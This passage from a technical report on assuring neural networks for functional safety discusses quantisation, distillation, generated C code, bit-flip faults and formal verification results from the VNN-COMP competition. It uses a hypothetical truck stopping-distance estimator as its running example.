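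Quantisation changes the function a network computes, and several tools can put a limit on the difference. *QEBVerif* (2022) first makes a quick, cautious estimate of the largest gap between the original and quantised networks' outputs over a region of inputs. If the estimate is inconclusive, it uses an exact solver. Debbas and colleagues follow a region through both networks as a *zonotope*, a many-sided symmetrical shape that records how the errors depend on one another. For small regions on ACAS Xu networks, one version of their method gave limits 70 to 85 per cent narrower than those from QEBVerif's comparable quick method, but QEBVerif's were narrower for larger regions. *CEG4N* (2022) instead starts from the requirement that a classifier's answers stay the same, and looks for the smallest number of bits per layer that meets it. If an input exposes a difference, the tool adds that input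 to the next search.

A limit on the gap is useful if the developers have already proved something about the original network. If quantisation can change the truck's estimate by at most 0.05 m, and the original estimate is always between 0.05 and 0.45 m too high, the quantised network still meets the specification. If the developers check the quantised network directly, they don't need the 0.05 m margin at each end of the range.

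Checking the quantised network directly can be harder than checking the original. A ReLU function has one bend, but a unit with an 8-bit output has 255 steps, and an exact solver may have to consider many of them. Debbas and colleagues say that exact methods for quantised networks take a lot of computation and are hard to scale. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) reports a collaboration with Airbus to verify 8-bit ACAS Xu networks. For this work, PyRAT's developers had to add support for the conversion from floating-point numbers to integers.

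*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which probably makes it harder than the NP-complete problem of verifying networks with ideal arithmetic. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) traces this difference, often attributed to quantisation, to the language of the requirements, which in the 2020 proof could refer to individual bits. It shows that for linear requirements, such as keeping the output between two numbers for a box of inputs, the problem is NP-complete with or without quantisation. Quantisation therefore leaves the worst case for verifying the truck's requirements in the same complexity class.

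If a network has few inputs, developers can check every combination of input values, as with a small logic-gate network. Three 8-bit inputs have 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, combinations, which take about 17 seconds to check at a million evaluations a second.

When a proof is needed, developers may be able to reuse part of an earlier one. *MUC-G4* carries over steps from the original network's proof to the proofs for its compressed versions. This worked fairly well after quantisation, because most units were still on or off for the same inputs. It worked less well after pruning, which changes that pattern more and leaves a longer search.

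### Distillation into a smaller network, a tree or rules

In distillation, the developers run a large trained model on many inputs, record its outputs, and train a simpler model to reproduce them. They can generate as many examples as they like, including cases that are rare in real data, such as fast stops with heavy loads. TR 5469 notes that a linear model can sometimes imitate the later stages of a complex one with negligible loss and is much easier to explain. Using a smaller non-linear network instead improves explainability less.

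The simpler model also copies the larger one's mistakes and adds its own. For the truck, imitating a large network makes no sense when the reference distance D is available, and the developers should compare the final model with D in any case.

The ACAS Xu networks imitate a table in much the same way, and they show how an average can hide a serious loss. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 public networks with the system's tables. The networks agreed in 92 to 99 per cent of cases where the table gave "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent where it advised a turn. Some of the disagreement may be due to the test, because these tables contain almost four times as many points as the one Julian and colleagues used for training. Disagreement with a table is not always dangerous, as the earlier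 simulations showed. Developers should still report agreement separately for the outputs that prevent accidents, because "do nothing" is nearly always the most common answer and so dominates an overall average.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyses whole encounters, in which each piece of advice changes the situation that follows, and finds some where the compressed system fails to prevent a collision.

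Boniol and colleagues instead compress the tables exactly, with *binary decision diagrams*. Such a diagram tests one bit of the input at a time and follows a branch for 0 or 1 until it reaches an answer. Unlike in an ordinary decision tree, identical branches merge, which saves a great deal of space. Each state takes 30 bits to describe, so reaching an answer takes at most 30 tests. For one of the five tables, testing the bits in a better order reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The researchers also checked that every state leads to exactly one piece of advice. The diagrams leave out the scores behind the advice, so they suit a system that needs only the final decision.

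For a safety function with yes-or-no or multiple-choice outputs, this is a serious alternative to a network. It gives the right answer at every point in the table, it has a fixed maximum running time, and an assessor can check it with established methods. However, it needs a table to start from, and it works well only when large areas of the table have the same answer.

A tree is less suitable for a smoothly varying number. Each leaf of an ordinary regression tree gives a single distance, so for the truck a leaf can cover only inputs whose reference distances are within 0.5 m of each other. Since D runs from 0 to just over 7.5 m, the tree needs at least 16 leaves, and in practice many more, because each leaf covers a box of inputs. Every leaf would be easy to check, but the twelve-entry lattice does the same job with fewer numbers and without jumps in the output.

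Researchers have also extracted rules from inside a network. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), they recorded which units were on or off in one ACAS Xu network with six layers of 50 units, then trained decision trees to link patterns in a layer to the network's advice. They found 25 patterns, and experts on the system confirmed that one property obtained with the method was correct and new to them.

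### Can a requirement trace to the whole network?

Clause 10.3.3 of TR 5469 covers all three kinds of reduction. It describes their benefits as secondary and says developers should analyse the risk of losing performance. According to the clause, fewer dimensions make a network easier to interpret, but even reduced networks "still exceed the capacity to understand the function of each parameter" in meeting a requirement.

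This is right for any network of a practical size. Removing 90 per cent of the weights in the 3-50-50-1 network would leave 270, and nobody could link each one to a line of the specification. That is impossible even for the weights of the two-unit network. Pruning will therefore not provide traceability if it has to reach every parameter.

The patterns in the ACAS Xu network suggest that single layers can have some meaning, but tracing requirements to layers isn't enough. TR 5469 argues convincingly that unexplained processing in other layers can invalidate an explanation taken from the middle of a network. A pattern avoids this objection if a solver has proved it for the complete network, but then the assurance comes from the proof, and the layer is just a convenient place to describe the pattern.

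Tracing each requirement to the whole function is more promising. Safety engineers use traceability for three purposes: to check that the design meets every requirement, to find parts of the design that no requirement calls for, and to see what a change affects. A proof that covers the entire operating domain serves the first purpose, but it serves the second only if the specification is tight enough. The truck's specification limits the estimate from above and below at every input, which leaves no room for unwanted behaviour. The helicopter estimator had only a limit on its average error, which leaves plenty of room for it. For the third purpose, the developers have to assume that any change affects everything and repeat every check, which is acceptable when the checks take minutes.

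Ladkin (2024) cautions in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software whose internal structure resists analysis, and that statistical evidence for safety software is controversial. Whole-function traceability should therefore be acceptable only when somebody has analysed the function exhaustively, rather than just sampled it. Even then, TR 5469 does not guarantee that an assessor will accept it.

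The clause also suggests dividing the network into modules, which can make tracing easier. If the truck's network estimated only the deceleration, as in the additive design, it would be a module with its own requirement.

### From a model file to running code

The developers first freeze the model's structure and parameters in a file and record a checksum so that everyone later works from the same version. A code generator then turns the file into C code. *A C Code Generator for Fast Inference and Simple Deployment* (2020) describes a generator that writes plain C with the weights as constants and needs only the standard math library. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) presents another generator, Keras2C, whose output suits static timing analysis. ACETONE, a similar tool for aircraft systems, generates C code intended for certification.

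Each layer of the 3-50-50-1 network can be written as two nested loops, one over the units and one over their inputs. The loops have fixed limits, and all memory is reserved before the program starts. The innermost step, a multiplication and an addition, runs exactly 2,700 times per estimate. If each step takes ten clock cycles on a 100 MHz processor, an estimate takes 0.27 milliseconds. At full speed, the truck travels about a millimetre in that time.

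Ten cycles is only an assumption. To find the *worst-case execution time*, an analyst has to use the slowest possible timing of every instruction and allow for interruptions and delays in reading memory. The network's fixed number of steps makes this easier, but developers can lose that advantage by skipping multiplications when a unit's output is zero, which makes the code faster on average but its timing variable.

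Using several processor cores makes the analysis harder because the cores can compete for the same memory. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) decide in advance which core runs each part of a network, and support the result with both a worst-case analysis and measurements. The truck's network needs only one core.

The code can behave differently from the model. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that the usual file formats leave out details of the arithmetic that affect the result. They give the example of SoftSign, a unit that computes x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic its output never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 for 15 and 0.93749994 for about 15.000003. Rounding therefore breaks monotonicity here, unlike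 in the monotonic ReLU networks described earlier, because SoftSign divides one rising quantity by another. (The next section takes up what rounding means for proofs.)

Automatic software verifiers are not yet ready to check the C code. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict in 11 per cent of cases, an incorrect one in 3 per cent, and none in the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Several improved sharply after the researchers published an earlier version of the benchmark, so the tools may become more reliable.

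For now, a better check is to run the model and the code on the same inputs and compare the outputs. The developers can require identical results if the calculations use integers, but they have to decide how much difference to allow if they use floating-point numbers. The truck's developers could run all 16.8 million combinations of 8-bit inputs on the truck's own processor in about 75 minutes, at 0.27 milliseconds each. If they also compare the results with D, they test the network, the generated code and the compiler together. Rounding the readings up to 8 bits adds less than 0.08 m to the reference distance, so the estimate may be at most 0.42 m too high for any combination.

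### Complete code coverage with hardly any tests

Statement and branch coverage showed little about the two-unit network. The strictest coverage measure in Part 3 of IEC 61508 is *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition can change a decision's outcome on its own. It is demanding for a line such as "if the cover is open and the motor is running, or the operator has pressed stop", because the line combines three conditions.

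The code for a ReLU network has no lines like that. Apart from checking whether a loop has ended, it only decides whether a total is above zero. That decision has a single condition, so MC/DC requires nothing beyond branch coverage, and one test can still give 100 per cent, as it did for the two-unit network. If the compiler uses an instruction that returns the larger of two numbers, the branch disappears and any test gives full coverage.

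Somebody could replace all 2,700 weights with random numbers and the tests would still reach 100 per cent code coverage. Full coverage means that the tests ran the loops, which may reveal a mistake in the loop code, but it is no evidence that the stopping distances are right. TR 5469 explains that coverage means more in ordinary software because the structure of the program partly follows the structure of the problem, so an untested branch usually corresponds to an untested situation. A trained network lacks this link between branches and situations.

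A code generator can also write a separate decision for every unit. Full coverage is then a little more informative, because it requires every unit to be on in one test and off in another. If a unit never turned off within the operating domain, full coverage would be impossible, and the developers would learn that they could simplify the network. But 100 units have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, and a few tests can switch every unit both ways while trying almost none of them.

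### Bit flips in the weights

Radiation or an electrical disturbance can flip a bit in memory, a random hardware failure whose effect depends heavily on how the program stores its numbers. In a floating-point number, some bits form an exponent, and flipping one of them can multiply the value enormously. In an integer, flipping a bit adds or subtracts a fixed amount, as *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) explains. With one-bit weights, the error is always small. Even in a network made mostly of integers, a fault in a scale factor shared by a whole layer affects every unit in that layer.

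Experiments on image classifiers support this. In *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), researchers disturbed a memory chip with electromagnetic pulses. Networks stored as 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point numbers lost a great deal of accuracy, while those stored as 8-bit or 4-bit integers held up better. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that one random bit flip in a quantised group of parameters in ResNet18, a common image network, caused a median accuracy loss of zero. When the flip was in one of the few groups that the software keeps at high precision, such as the biases, the median loss was 75 percentage points. TR 5469 rates the vulnerability of deep networks to such errors as low, which may be true of most weights but is clearly not true of all parameters.

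The truck's range check catches only impossible distances, so a smaller error can be worse than a huge one. For example, the two-unit network has an output weight of 0.8. If the top exponent bit of its floating-point form flips, the weight becomes about 2.7 × 10³⁸. With half a tonne on a 3 per cent slope at 2 m/s, the estimate then overflows to infinity, so the range check rejects it and the truck brakes. In integer form, with s = 1/16, the weight is 13. If the bit worth 8 flips, the weight becomes 5 and the estimate for the same conditions drops from 1.4 m to 0.7 m, which the range check accepts. The figures for image classifiers measure lost accuracy, not how often a fault produces a believable but dangerous answer.

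Developers can find out by *fault injection*, flipping bits deliberately and observing the effect. The quantised 3-50-50-1 network has 24,832 bits of parameters. At a million evaluations a second, trying each flip takes about four minutes on 10,000 inputs and less than five days on all 16.8 million inputs. For larger quantised networks, *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) presents a formal method for checking whether bit flips in the parameters could change a network's answer, and applies it to ACAS Xu.

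Faults can also build up if nobody corrects them. *SPINE* (2026) simulates this on small microcontrollers and finds that the layers nearest the input largely determine when a network fails. Packing several low-precision weights into one memory word also makes the network less resilient, because it removes unused bits that could flip harmlessly. The researchers plan to reload only the most sensitive weights from a clean copy. The truck's weights take up 3,104 bytes, so it can reload all of them.

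A checksum is the simplest protection. The program calculates it from the stored parameters and compares it with the value recorded when the developers froze the model. A 32-bit cyclic redundancy check, a common type, detects any single bit flip and misses random corruption only about once in four billion cases. At ten clock cycles a byte, the check would take 0.31 milliseconds, so the truck could check its parameters before every estimate. If the check fails, the truck brakes or reloads the parameters. A network of many megabytes would take far longer to check, and a dangerous fault could affect its output in the meantime.

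The checksum does not detect processor faults during the calculation. Running the calculation twice and comparing the results catches a brief disturbance. A permanent fault could affect both runs equally, so the program should also evaluate a few fixed inputs with known answers, or a second processor should repeat the calculation. TR 5469 lists other kinds of redundancy, including three calculations with a vote. Copies of the same network, like the blade guard's identical backup controller, give no protection against a systematic failure. Networks that different teams train on different data are less likely to share a mistake, but the developers would have to show how independent the networks are.

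## Proving properties of the trained network

The simplest way to prove a property is to test the network on every possible input. This works for the truck only because its three 8-bit inputs have 16.8 million combinations. Testing all combinations of six such inputs would take almost nine years at a million evaluations a second. *Formal verification* instead uses calculation to cover a whole region of inputs. It either proves that the property holds throughout the region or finds an input that violates it.

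Let P be a condition on the inputs, Q a condition on the outputs, and N(x) the network's output for the input x. Verification means determining whether there is an x for which P(x) is true and Q(N(x)) is false. Such an x is a *counterexample*, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. If there is none, the property holds for every input that satisfies P. A verification tool may run out of time before it determines whether a counterexample exists.

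For the truck, P restricts each scaled input to between 0 and 1. The truck's requirement, D ≤ N ≤ D + 0.5, depends on the inputs through D, but the usual file format made it hard to refer to inputs in Q. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of test problems whose designers solved this by adding layers to the network. In one set, the added layers copy the inputs to the output so that Q can refer to them. In the other, they calculate how far the outputs violate a physical constraint. The truck's developers could likewise add layers that calculate N − D, and write Q to require that the result stay between 0 and 0.5.

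They could also reuse the cells from the corner argument and prove that N stays within the same limits throughout each cell. The network doesn't have to be monotonic for this, although the reference does.

### Bounds and branching

Consider a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

where ReLU(z) means max(0, z). The simplest method, *interval bounds*, follows the lowest and highest possible values through the network. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU unit outputs between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2.

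This limit is correct but too high. To reach 2, x₁ would have to exceed x₂ by 1 while x₂ exceeded x₁ by 1. Interval bounds treat the two units as independent, so they allow this impossible combination.

*Branching* removes the problem by considering the two signs of x₁ − x₂ separately. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit is off and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first unit is off and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The true bound is therefore 1. If the requirement were y ≤ 1.5, a single split would be enough to prove it, whereas interval bounds alone would not.

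*Linear bounds* are a compromise between the two. Suppose a unit's total z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The ReLU curve then lies on or below the straight line joining its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The ReLU function also lies on or above the line αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the example, with z = x₁ − x₂, the upper lines for the two units are (1 + z)/2 and (1 − z)/2. They add up to exactly 1, so linear bounds give the right answer without branching.

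Linear bounds are not always exact. Suppose z is again between −1 and 1, and a network's output is ReLU(z + 0.5) − 2 × ReLU(z). Interval bounds give an upper limit of 1.5. Linear bounds limit the first term to at most 0.75z + 0.75 and the second to at most −2αz, for any α from 0 to 1. The resulting limit on the output is 1.5 with α = 0 and 2 with α = 1, but it falls to 0.75 with α = 0.375 because the z terms cancel. The true maximum is 0.5, and bounding the output separately for negative and non-negative z is enough to prove it.

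Practical tools combine these steps in a search called *branch and bound*. They calculate bounds for the whole region, and if these don't show whether the property holds, they split the region and try again on each part. They discard each part they prove safe and stop if they find a counterexample. α,β-CROWN, the most successful tool of this kind, also adjusts slopes like α throughout the network to tighten the bounds. Another tool, PyRAT, splits the input ranges for small networks and the signs of ReLU units for large ones.

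Given enough time, a *complete* tool keeps splitting until it reaches an answer. An incomplete one stops at some point and may return "unknown". That result leaves the developer without a proof, though it isn't evidence that the network is unsafe.

### Why the exact problem is hard

In the worst case, an exact search may have to check a large share of the on-off combinations of the ReLU units, and each unit whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of combinations.

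Nobody knows a method that always avoids this, because ReLU networks can represent logic puzzles. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "not x" is 1 − x, "x₁ or x₂" is 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and "x₁ and x₂" is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). An input could take other values, such as 0.4, but a second output can exclude them by using x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Manino and colleagues supply this formula as a correction to an earlier proof, whose condition excluded no values.

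With these pieces, anyone can build a network that outputs 1 for some permitted input only if a given logical formula has a solution. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore quickly determine whether any such formula has a solution. This problem, called satisfiability, is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Verification belongs to the same class because someone who knows which units are on in a counterexample can quickly find the counterexample by solving linear inequalities.

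The worst case is a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify. In a small region of inputs, a verifier can often use bounds to show that most units are always on or always off, which leaves few to split into separate cases. The 2026 competition even included 100 networks built from random logical formulas, with up to 100 inputs, and four tools solved all of them.

### From days to seconds

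The ACAS Xu networks, which advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, were the first realistic test. *Reluplex* (2017) extended the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities, into a solver that could handle networks ten times as large as earlier methods could. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver temporarily allows a ReLU unit's input and output to be inconsistent, then repairs the inconsistency. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only when repairs are not enough, so it can often avoid splitting.

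The benchmark has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. Four of its ten properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 cases to check. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original solving times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case, many of them in about two seconds. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

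Branching still matters at this size. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic competitor that uses linear bounds without branching, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

The annual competition VNN-COMP has compared verification tools on common problems since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 questions about networks with roughly 100 to 138 million parameters. The proposer of each set chose its time limits, which normally totalled no more than six hours. α,β-CROWN came first with 3,164 correct answers (94 per cent), made up of 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

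The overall percentage hides large differences between types of network:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per question | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | About 30 s on average | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | About 6 min on average | 62 of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
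| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 min | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A transformer with 76,000 parameters can be harder to verify than VGG16, which has almost 2,000 times as many. No tool proved any property of the binarised traffic-sign networks, so replacing weights with +1 and −1 doesn't make an image network easy to verify. Difficulty also depends on the range of inputs a property covers. Some of the VGG16 properties let only one pixel change, while the ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of aircraft positions and speeds.

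These figures don't measure how often the tools would succeed in ordinary use. The proposers of several image problems removed the easy questions beforehand, which lowers the percentages. But the teams could tune their tools to each set of problems, which a developer with a new network can't easily do.

Verifying plain ReLU networks with about five inputs and 300 hidden units is now routine. A developer can expect an answer about a large region of inputs within a few minutes on a single graphics card. The truck's 3-50-50-1 network is smaller, although the narrow band between D and D + 0.5 may require a lot of splitting. For image classifiers with millions of parameters, verification tools often succeed on a tiny region around one image, but none can prove that the network recognises pedestrians in general.

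### What a proof covers

A proof covers only the stated property. The ACAS Xu networks satisfied 139 of the stated requirements, but the ones that Boniol and colleagues tested often differed from the system's tables on when to turn. These results are consistent because none of the ten properties requires the network to match the table everywhere.

The most common property in this field is *local robustness*, which means that small changes to a given example change the network's output little or not at all. A network can be locally robust around an example and still give the wrong output for it. For instance, the estimates from the truck's two-unit network change little but are too short.

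Local proofs also apply only near the chosen examples. In one competition problem, an indoor robot's camera moves slightly. The best tools answered 99 of the problem's 100 questions, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Proving stability under larger changes is much harder, even for networks trained to be verifiable. On a standard set of small colour photographs, one such network classified 84 per cent correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer stable for 66 per cent when each colour value changed by up to 2 steps on a 255-step scale. For a similar network and a change of 8 steps, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

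Cordeiro and colleagues distinguish local properties like these from *domain-specific* properties, which describe ranges of physical quantities, and *hyper-properties*, which compare the network's outputs for any two inputs. The limits on the truck's error are domain-specific. The requirement that the estimate never falls as the speed rises is a hyper-property, because a counterexample consists of two speeds. The competition's original file format couldn't refer to two runs of one network, but a new version released in 2026 can. In a new set of 50 questions on whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, four tools found a counterexample for every question. Developers should therefore not assume that a plain network trained without a constraint is monotonic.

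The proof also has to cover the right inputs. The tool works on scaled numbers, while the requirement is in metres per second. If the truck's program divided the speed by 5 instead of 4, a proof about the network would still be valid, but every estimate would be for too low a speed. Cordeiro and colleagues call this kind of mismatch the *embedding gap*. The simplest remedy is to treat the scaling as the first layer of the network and verify both together.

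### Rounding

Most verification tools model the network with exact real numbers, but the truck's program rounds after every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, calculating 100,000,000 + 3 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, because the computer rounds 100,000,003 to 100,000,000. Subtracting first gives 3. A proof that the result is 3 would therefore be wrong for a program that calculates from left to right.

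Networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but small rounding errors can matter when a property only just holds. Manino and colleagues translated competition problems with known counterexamples into C code and ran them. For 2 of the 208 problems, the known counterexamples no longer broke the property. Rounding had removed these failures, and it could also create a failure in a network that a tool had proved safe. Researchers have built networks that exploit this.

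A direct solution is to verify the C code, including its rounding, but one study found this method not yet ready. Its test programs included 450 that satisfied their property and 462 that did not. The researchers knew the correct answer for each program because they had built it to have that answer, tried every possible 32-bit input, or already had a counterexample. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program.

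The most productive tool, CBMC, gave 371 correct verdicts and 121 false alarms. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. PeSCo made the most dangerous kind of mistake, declaring ten unsafe programs safe. On average, the tools solved 3 per cent of the 296 programs containing control networks with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 units. They solved none of the 35 programs with similar networks from another application.

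For a small network, leaving a margin is more practical. If the truck's developers can show that rounding never changes the estimate by more than 1 mm, they can prove in exact arithmetic that the estimate is between 0.001 and 0.499 m too high. The verification tool also needs to round safely, with lower limits rounded down and upper limits rounded up. PyRAT's developers say the tool accounts for rounding on an ordinary processor, but they don't say this of the faster version for graphics cards. If the network uses only integers and has few inputs, testing every combination of input values on the truck's own processor avoids the issue.

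The competition has had trouble with rounding too. Until 2026, its organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a property only if a small tolerance was allowed, so one tool could correctly prove a property that another had apparently refuted. They now check the inputs exactly. If an output meets the condition for a counterexample only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't mark another tool wrong for answering that the property holds.

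This can still produce contradictory results. In a set of 50 questions about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while PyRAT and another tool, Vibecheck, each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one question therefore received both a proof and a counterexample, yet none of the three tools lost points. A developer who gets such a result should assume that the property has no safety margin and change the network or the requirement.

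### Trusting the tool

Verification tools contain bugs. In the main track in 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such failure, NeuralSAT had 94 and a new tool called Agate had 955, mainly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. These totals don't separate invalid counterexamples, which waste engineers' time, from false proofs, which can lead engineers to put a dangerous network into service.

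False proofs are also harder to detect. The tool ACT reported that all 200 properties in the vision transformer problems held, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove. The proposers had already removed the properties for which they found counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining set may not expose unsound tools. ACT may have been right, but the competition results can't confirm this, and the tool gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere.

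Some tools report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox, for example, samples the network, searches for extreme outputs and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, but SobolBox reported that 115 of the ACAS Xu properties held, and none of those answers was wrong. An assessor therefore has to know which method produced a verdict.

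Using two tools helps if they are independent. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN use the same software library to calculate bounds, so a bug in that library could make both wrong. The developers can also test a tool on networks with known faults. For example, it should find that the truck network with the output weight of −1.5 underestimates the distance at high speed. They can also run the network on random inputs and check that every unit's output lies within the bounds the tool calculated, since any value outside them reveals a bug.

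A stronger remedy is a *proof certificate*, a record of the proof that a separate program can check. For the two-input example, the certificate would list the cases x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ ≥ x₁. In the first case, y = x₁ − x₂, and adding the known limits x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 1. The second case is the same with the inputs exchanged. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that the sums are right. It can use exact fractions, and its check doesn't depend on how the tool chose its splits.

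Engineers then have to trust only the checker, which can be far smaller than a tool that searches on a graphics card. The certificate may be huge, because it needs an entry for every case the search considered. It also doesn't reveal mistakes in the property, and if the proof is about real numbers, it doesn't cover rounding in the truck's computer. Researchers have worked on certificates for neural networks since at least 2022, but VNN-COMP doesn't require them. Its organisers describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

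Certificates could make it much easier to do *tool qualification*, which means showing that a development tool is dependable enough for the way its results are used. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 divides offline tools into three classes. T1 covers tools with no influence on the running code, such as text editors. T2 covers tools that could miss a fault but not introduce one, such as verifiers. T3 covers tools whose output contributes to the running code, such as compilers, and would include the truck's training program and code generator.

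For a T2 tool, developers need documentation that clearly defines its behaviour and any limits on its use. They also have to assess how much they rely on the tool, work out how it could fail, and reduce the effect of those failures. They rely on it heavily if a proof replaces most of the testing, but much less if they also run every input on the finished processor.

The competition's original file format for properties had no formal definition, so each team wrote its own program to read it, and these programs differed subtly. The 2026 version has a formal grammar, but the usual format for networks is still loosely defined. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, in one sentence without a mathematical definition. A working group is preparing a version of this format for safety-related systems.

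Users can also make mistakes when specifying a property. In the competition's format, they describe the violation they are looking for rather than the property they want. If someone accidentally required the truck's speed to be both below 0 and above 4 m/s, the verifier would correctly report that no counterexample exists, because no input satisfies both conditions. Before trusting a proof, developers should check that at least one ordinary input satisfies the input conditions.

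Tool qualification must also account for software written with AI assistants. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant. It came second in 2026, with 3,108 correct answers and no incorrect ones, but it would be hard to qualify based on its development process. Certificates would let its developers qualify a small checker instead.

### How much of the domain fails

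A counterexample shows that a network can fail, but not whether the failure affects one isolated input or a tenth of the operating domain. Knowing the extent of the failure helps developers decide whether to retrain the network, narrow the domain or use a fallback in part of it.

Finding the exact extent is at least as hard as verification, because the tool has to find every region that fails instead of just one failing input. This counting problem is #P-hard. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) uses sampling instead. Its method trains decision trees on the network's outputs to divide the inputs into boxes. It keeps the boxes where every sample so far has satisfied the property, tests each with n further random samples, and discards any box where a sample fails.

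If a box is bad, meaning that no more than a share R of it satisfies the property, the chance that all n samples from it satisfy the property is at most Rⁿ. To keep this chance below δ, n must be at least ln δ / ln R. With R at 99.9 per cent and δ at 0.1 per cent, that is 6,905 samples per box, however many inputs the network has. The guarantee applies to each box separately, so if the method tests 1,000 bad boxes, it may accept one of them.

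Such a box can still contain failures, so this method can't prove that the truck never underestimates. The share of the domain that fails also differs from the probability of failure in service, because machines spend much more time in some conditions than in others. To allow for this, Corsi and colleagues derive an upper limit by multiplying the share of failures within the certified region by the size of that region and by a factor for how heavily the robot uses its most frequent conditions. If 0.1 per cent of a region that makes up 90 per cent of the domain may fail, and the robot spends up to 50 times the average amount of time in some conditions, up to 4.5 per cent of its decisions could be unsafe. This limit is pessimistic, but a 0.1 per cent share still can't be treated as a failure rate of one in a thousand.

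Another way to get more than a yes or no is to prove a weaker property. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) gives the example of a robot that reads road signs. The network's score for "stop" lies between 1 and 3 and its score for "yield" between 2 and 4, so the tool can't determine which will be higher. But if every other score is lower, it can prove that the answer will be one of these two and never a speed limit. That may be enough if the robot slows down for both signs.

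The truck's developers could do something similar with numbers. If they can't prove that the estimate is never too short, they may be able to prove that it is never more than 0.1 m too short. The program can then add 0.1 m to every estimate, which removes the underestimates but uses up 0.1 m of the 0.5 m allowed for overestimates.

### A network in a control loop

Even if every estimate is proved long enough, the truck may not stop in time. Suppose the program compares the estimate with the clear distance ahead ten times a second, and the truck is travelling at 2 m/s. If the clear distance is just greater than the estimate at one check, the truck keeps going and moves 0.2 m before the next. If the estimate exactly equalled the true stopping distance, the truck would then stop almost 0.2 m too far on. The program therefore has to add the distance travelled between checks to the estimate, and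 analysing the network alone would not reveal this.

Proving a property is harder when a network controls a machine continuously, because each output affects the next inputs. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) points out that decisions that each look harmless can together cause a dangerous failure much later. If a controller can take one of k paths at each step, there are kᴴ possible sequences over H steps. With two paths and 50 steps, that is about 10¹⁵ sequences.

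*Reachability analysis* follows a set of states instead of individual sequences. It starts with every state the machine could be in, calculates every possible output of the controller, and uses a model of the machine to find all the states that could follow. It then repeats the calculation from this new set. If none of the sets includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps calculated.

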